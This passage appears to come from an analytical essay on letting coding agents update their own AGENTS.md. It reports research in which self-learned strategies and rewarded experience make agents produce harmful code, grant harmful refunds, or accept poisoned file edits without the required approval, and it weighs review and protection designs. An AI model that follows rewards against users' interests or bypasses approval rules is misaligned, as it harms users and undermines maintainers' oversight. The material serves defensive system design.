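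*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method in which agents improve both the text and the procedure for writing it. The paper reports that this method reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts, and that it trained 13.6 times faster. The texts the method produced ranged from about 1,500 to 86,000 tokens.

These methods make premise 2 more plausible for tasks that an agent can practise many times and score. Tests give a bug fix in the booking repository a rough score, but a rule about who may push to the main branch has no such score. The maintainers also couldn't read 86,000 tokens as carefully as they can read a 200-line AGENTS.md.

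An agent's own lessons can also make it less safe, even without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) calls this *misevolution*. In one test, SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through programming tasks for three rounds and summarised strategies from its attempts. Before these rounds, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its input and the model's parameters unchanged, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

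The researchers also tested seven models on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, giving them records of past actions and the feedback those actions received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even when it harmed the user or the business. None of the models did this without the records. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the result shows how models respond to misleading experience but not how often they accumulate it.

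In a longer customer-service simulation, an agent behaved steadily until its safety collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to associate refunds with good ratings. A single interaction was apparently enough to change the agent's behaviour, though the exact timing is uncertain because each measurement used only ten test questions.

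Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering just over a quarter of the drop in refusals.

These experiments concern memories, but an agent could write the same lessons into AGENTS.md. A maintainer would probably see nothing wrong with a strategy for solving programming tasks, so reviewing each line may not prevent this kind of harm. The team would also have to test how the agent behaves after the file changes.

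### The file-protection experiment

The most direct evidence for premise 3 comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested a protective rule on OpenClaw. They added the rule to AGENTS.md to cover that file, SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md and MEMORY.md. Before making a change that could affect later sessions, the agent had to show the user the proposed text and wait for approval, and it could not write the change in the same message as the proposal. The rule also called for special attention to e-mail addresses, web addresses and instructions for actions the agent would later carry out automatically.

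The test used two matched sets of prompts. The malicious set came from the poisoning experiments and tried to plant false facts or untrustworthy contacts. The legitimate set had the same structure but requested ordinary updates, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details. To see whether the agent had accepted a change, the researchers compared its files before and after the session. The table shows the percentage of changes that the agents made, averaged over five runs:

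| Prompts | Protective rule | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | No | 92.6 | 89.5 | 97.4 | 68.4 | 87.0 |
| Malicious | Yes | 16.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Legitimate | No | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Legitimate | Yes | 13.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 6.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents couldn't distinguish malicious changes from legitimate ones, and that the rule effectively stopped the agents from learning. They call this a fundamental tradeoff between evolution and safety.

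The 6.2% seems to measure how often agents failed to wait for approval, not how many useful updates their owner would permanently lose. The description of the test doesn't mention anyone approving a proposal. An agent that obeyed the rule perfectly would therefore have shown the legitimate update, stopped and waited, and the file comparison would have counted the update as blocked. Measuring the loss would take a second message that approves or rejects each proposal.

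For the malicious prompts, the test also didn't measure how many proposals an owner would have approved. These prompts came over Telegram, as an owner's would, so their sender could presumably have approved the proposals too.

Because the rule required waiting in both cases, similar rates are weak evidence of whether the agents could tell the prompts apart. Without the rule, all four models made every legitimate update, but Opus 4.6 refused nearly a third of the malicious ones, so it could distinguish some of them. The other three refused between 3% and 11%.

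The rule was also only advisory, and Sonnet 4.5 still made about one in six malicious changes without waiting for approval. A scaffold that held every write until it was approved would have prevented this.

Premise 3 is therefore too strong. Write protection stops an agent from changing AGENTS.md directly, but the agent can still propose a correction. Handling the proposal takes maintainers' time and delays the correction.

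### Ways to combine protection with updates

The booking team could keep AGENTS.md read-only and ask the agent to submit corrections as separate pull requests. Asking matters because agents rarely suggest corrections unprompted. Small proposals are easier to review, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that large generated rewrites make contradictions and outdated claims harder to detect. It describes a checklist of 35 rules whose header still gave the count as 29. verl-omni asks anyone who adds a rule to check the surrounding text for outdated or redundant material, which would help with such errors but makes each proposal take longer.

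A section that the agent can write to directly would avoid the delay. It would have to be a separate file, since file permissions and path rules apply to whole files. AGENTS.md could include an instruction to consult that file for test commands and folder locations. The agent would then follow the file on where the tests are, but not on who may push to the main branch. As with the agent's notes, that limit would be hard to enforce, and the "references" instruction in the misevolution tests only partly worked. Restricting the file to fixed-format fields, like the one for the time zone, would help.

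Giving each note an expiry date would counteract the tendency to add lines without removing old ones, but a fixed date is a poor guide to when a line becomes wrong. Xu and Wu describe outdated instructions that remained for 13 days in Supabase's repository and 24 days in Codex's, so a 30-day limit might have come too late for both. Removing an outdated line also doesn't supply the correct information. In the tests by Mehtiyev and colleagues, Sonnet needed as many tool calls with no test command as with the outdated one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Rules such as the ban on editing the payment code should not expire, since people may not notice that they are gone.

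The team could automatically accept corrections to facts that a program can check. For example, when the agent proposes a new path for the test folder, a script could accept the edit if the old path no longer exists, the new one does, and Git's history records the move. Treude and Baltes suggest a similar division of labour, in which a fixed program finds the outdated reference and a language model proposes the replacement.

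In the experiments with the outdated command, agents shortened its output by piping it to another program, and the shell then returned a success status although no tests had run. A script that checked only that status would have accepted the broken command, so it should also confirm that some tests ran. Because a command can work and still do harm, the script should accept only commands of a known form and run them in a sandbox.

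Programs can also flag possible errors without changing the file. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a script that reads recent commits at the start of a session and warns the agent when source files have changed but their documentation hasn't. For the same purpose, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a document that stores a hash of the material it summarises. A false alarm wastes some attention but can't change AGENTS.md.

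The remaining option is to let the agent write freely and rely on Git to restore an earlier version. This gives the fastest corrections, but a bad line affects every session until somebody finds it. Restoring AGENTS.md also doesn't undo what agents did in the meantime, such as issuing refunds, or remove copies of the line from their notes. To find bad lines sooner, the team could rerun its sample tasks after each batch of edits and include some that the agent should refuse.

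### A week of proposals

An example with invented numbers shows how these designs compare. Suppose agents propose 20 edits a week to the booking team's AGENTS.md. Fifteen correct a path or command, and five add or change a rule in free text. One edit in each group is bad. A maintainer takes six minutes to review an edit. She misses 30% of bad edits when she reviews 20 a week and 10% when she reviews five, because she pays closer attention to each. A script misses 10% of bad paths and commands. A bad edit that gets through stays in the file unnoticed for ten weeks.

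Over time, the average number of bad edits in the file is

bad edits accepted per week × weeks that each one stays.

| Design | Review time per week | Bad edits accepted per week | Bad edits in the file | Bad edits in the file with a four-week expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write directly | 0 minutes | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| A maintainer reviews everything | 120 minutes | 0.6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| A script checks facts and a maintainer reviews free text | 30 minutes | 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 |
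| Nobody may change the file | 0 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last design loses all 18 good edits every week. The mixed design accepts fewer bad edits than full review and takes a quarter of the time. Even if the maintainer paid no closer attention to the shorter list and still missed 30% of bad free-text edits, the mixed design would accept 0.4 bad edits a week, compared with 0.6 under full review. But if the script missed half of the bad facts, the two designs would accept the same number of bad edits. Direct writing could keep the number of bad edits in the file to two, as the mixed design does, only if the team found and reversed each one within a week.

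Expiry reduces the number of bad edits but adds work. The script can renew facts by checking them again, but a maintainer has to renew the free-text rules. If each good free-text edit adds one rule, the file gains four a week and has 48 after twelve weeks. With a four-week expiry, about 12 would then come up for renewal each week. Renewing them at six minutes each would take 72 minutes, more than twice the time spent on new proposals. The team would need to delete rules regularly or give the important ones no expiry date.

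The table also counts every bad edit equally. An edit that names the wrong test folder might make an agent waste two tool calls, while one that permits direct pushes could lead it to put unreviewed code on the main branch. The maintainers could use some of the 90 minutes they save to run the agent on sample tasks with each new free-text rule before accepting it.
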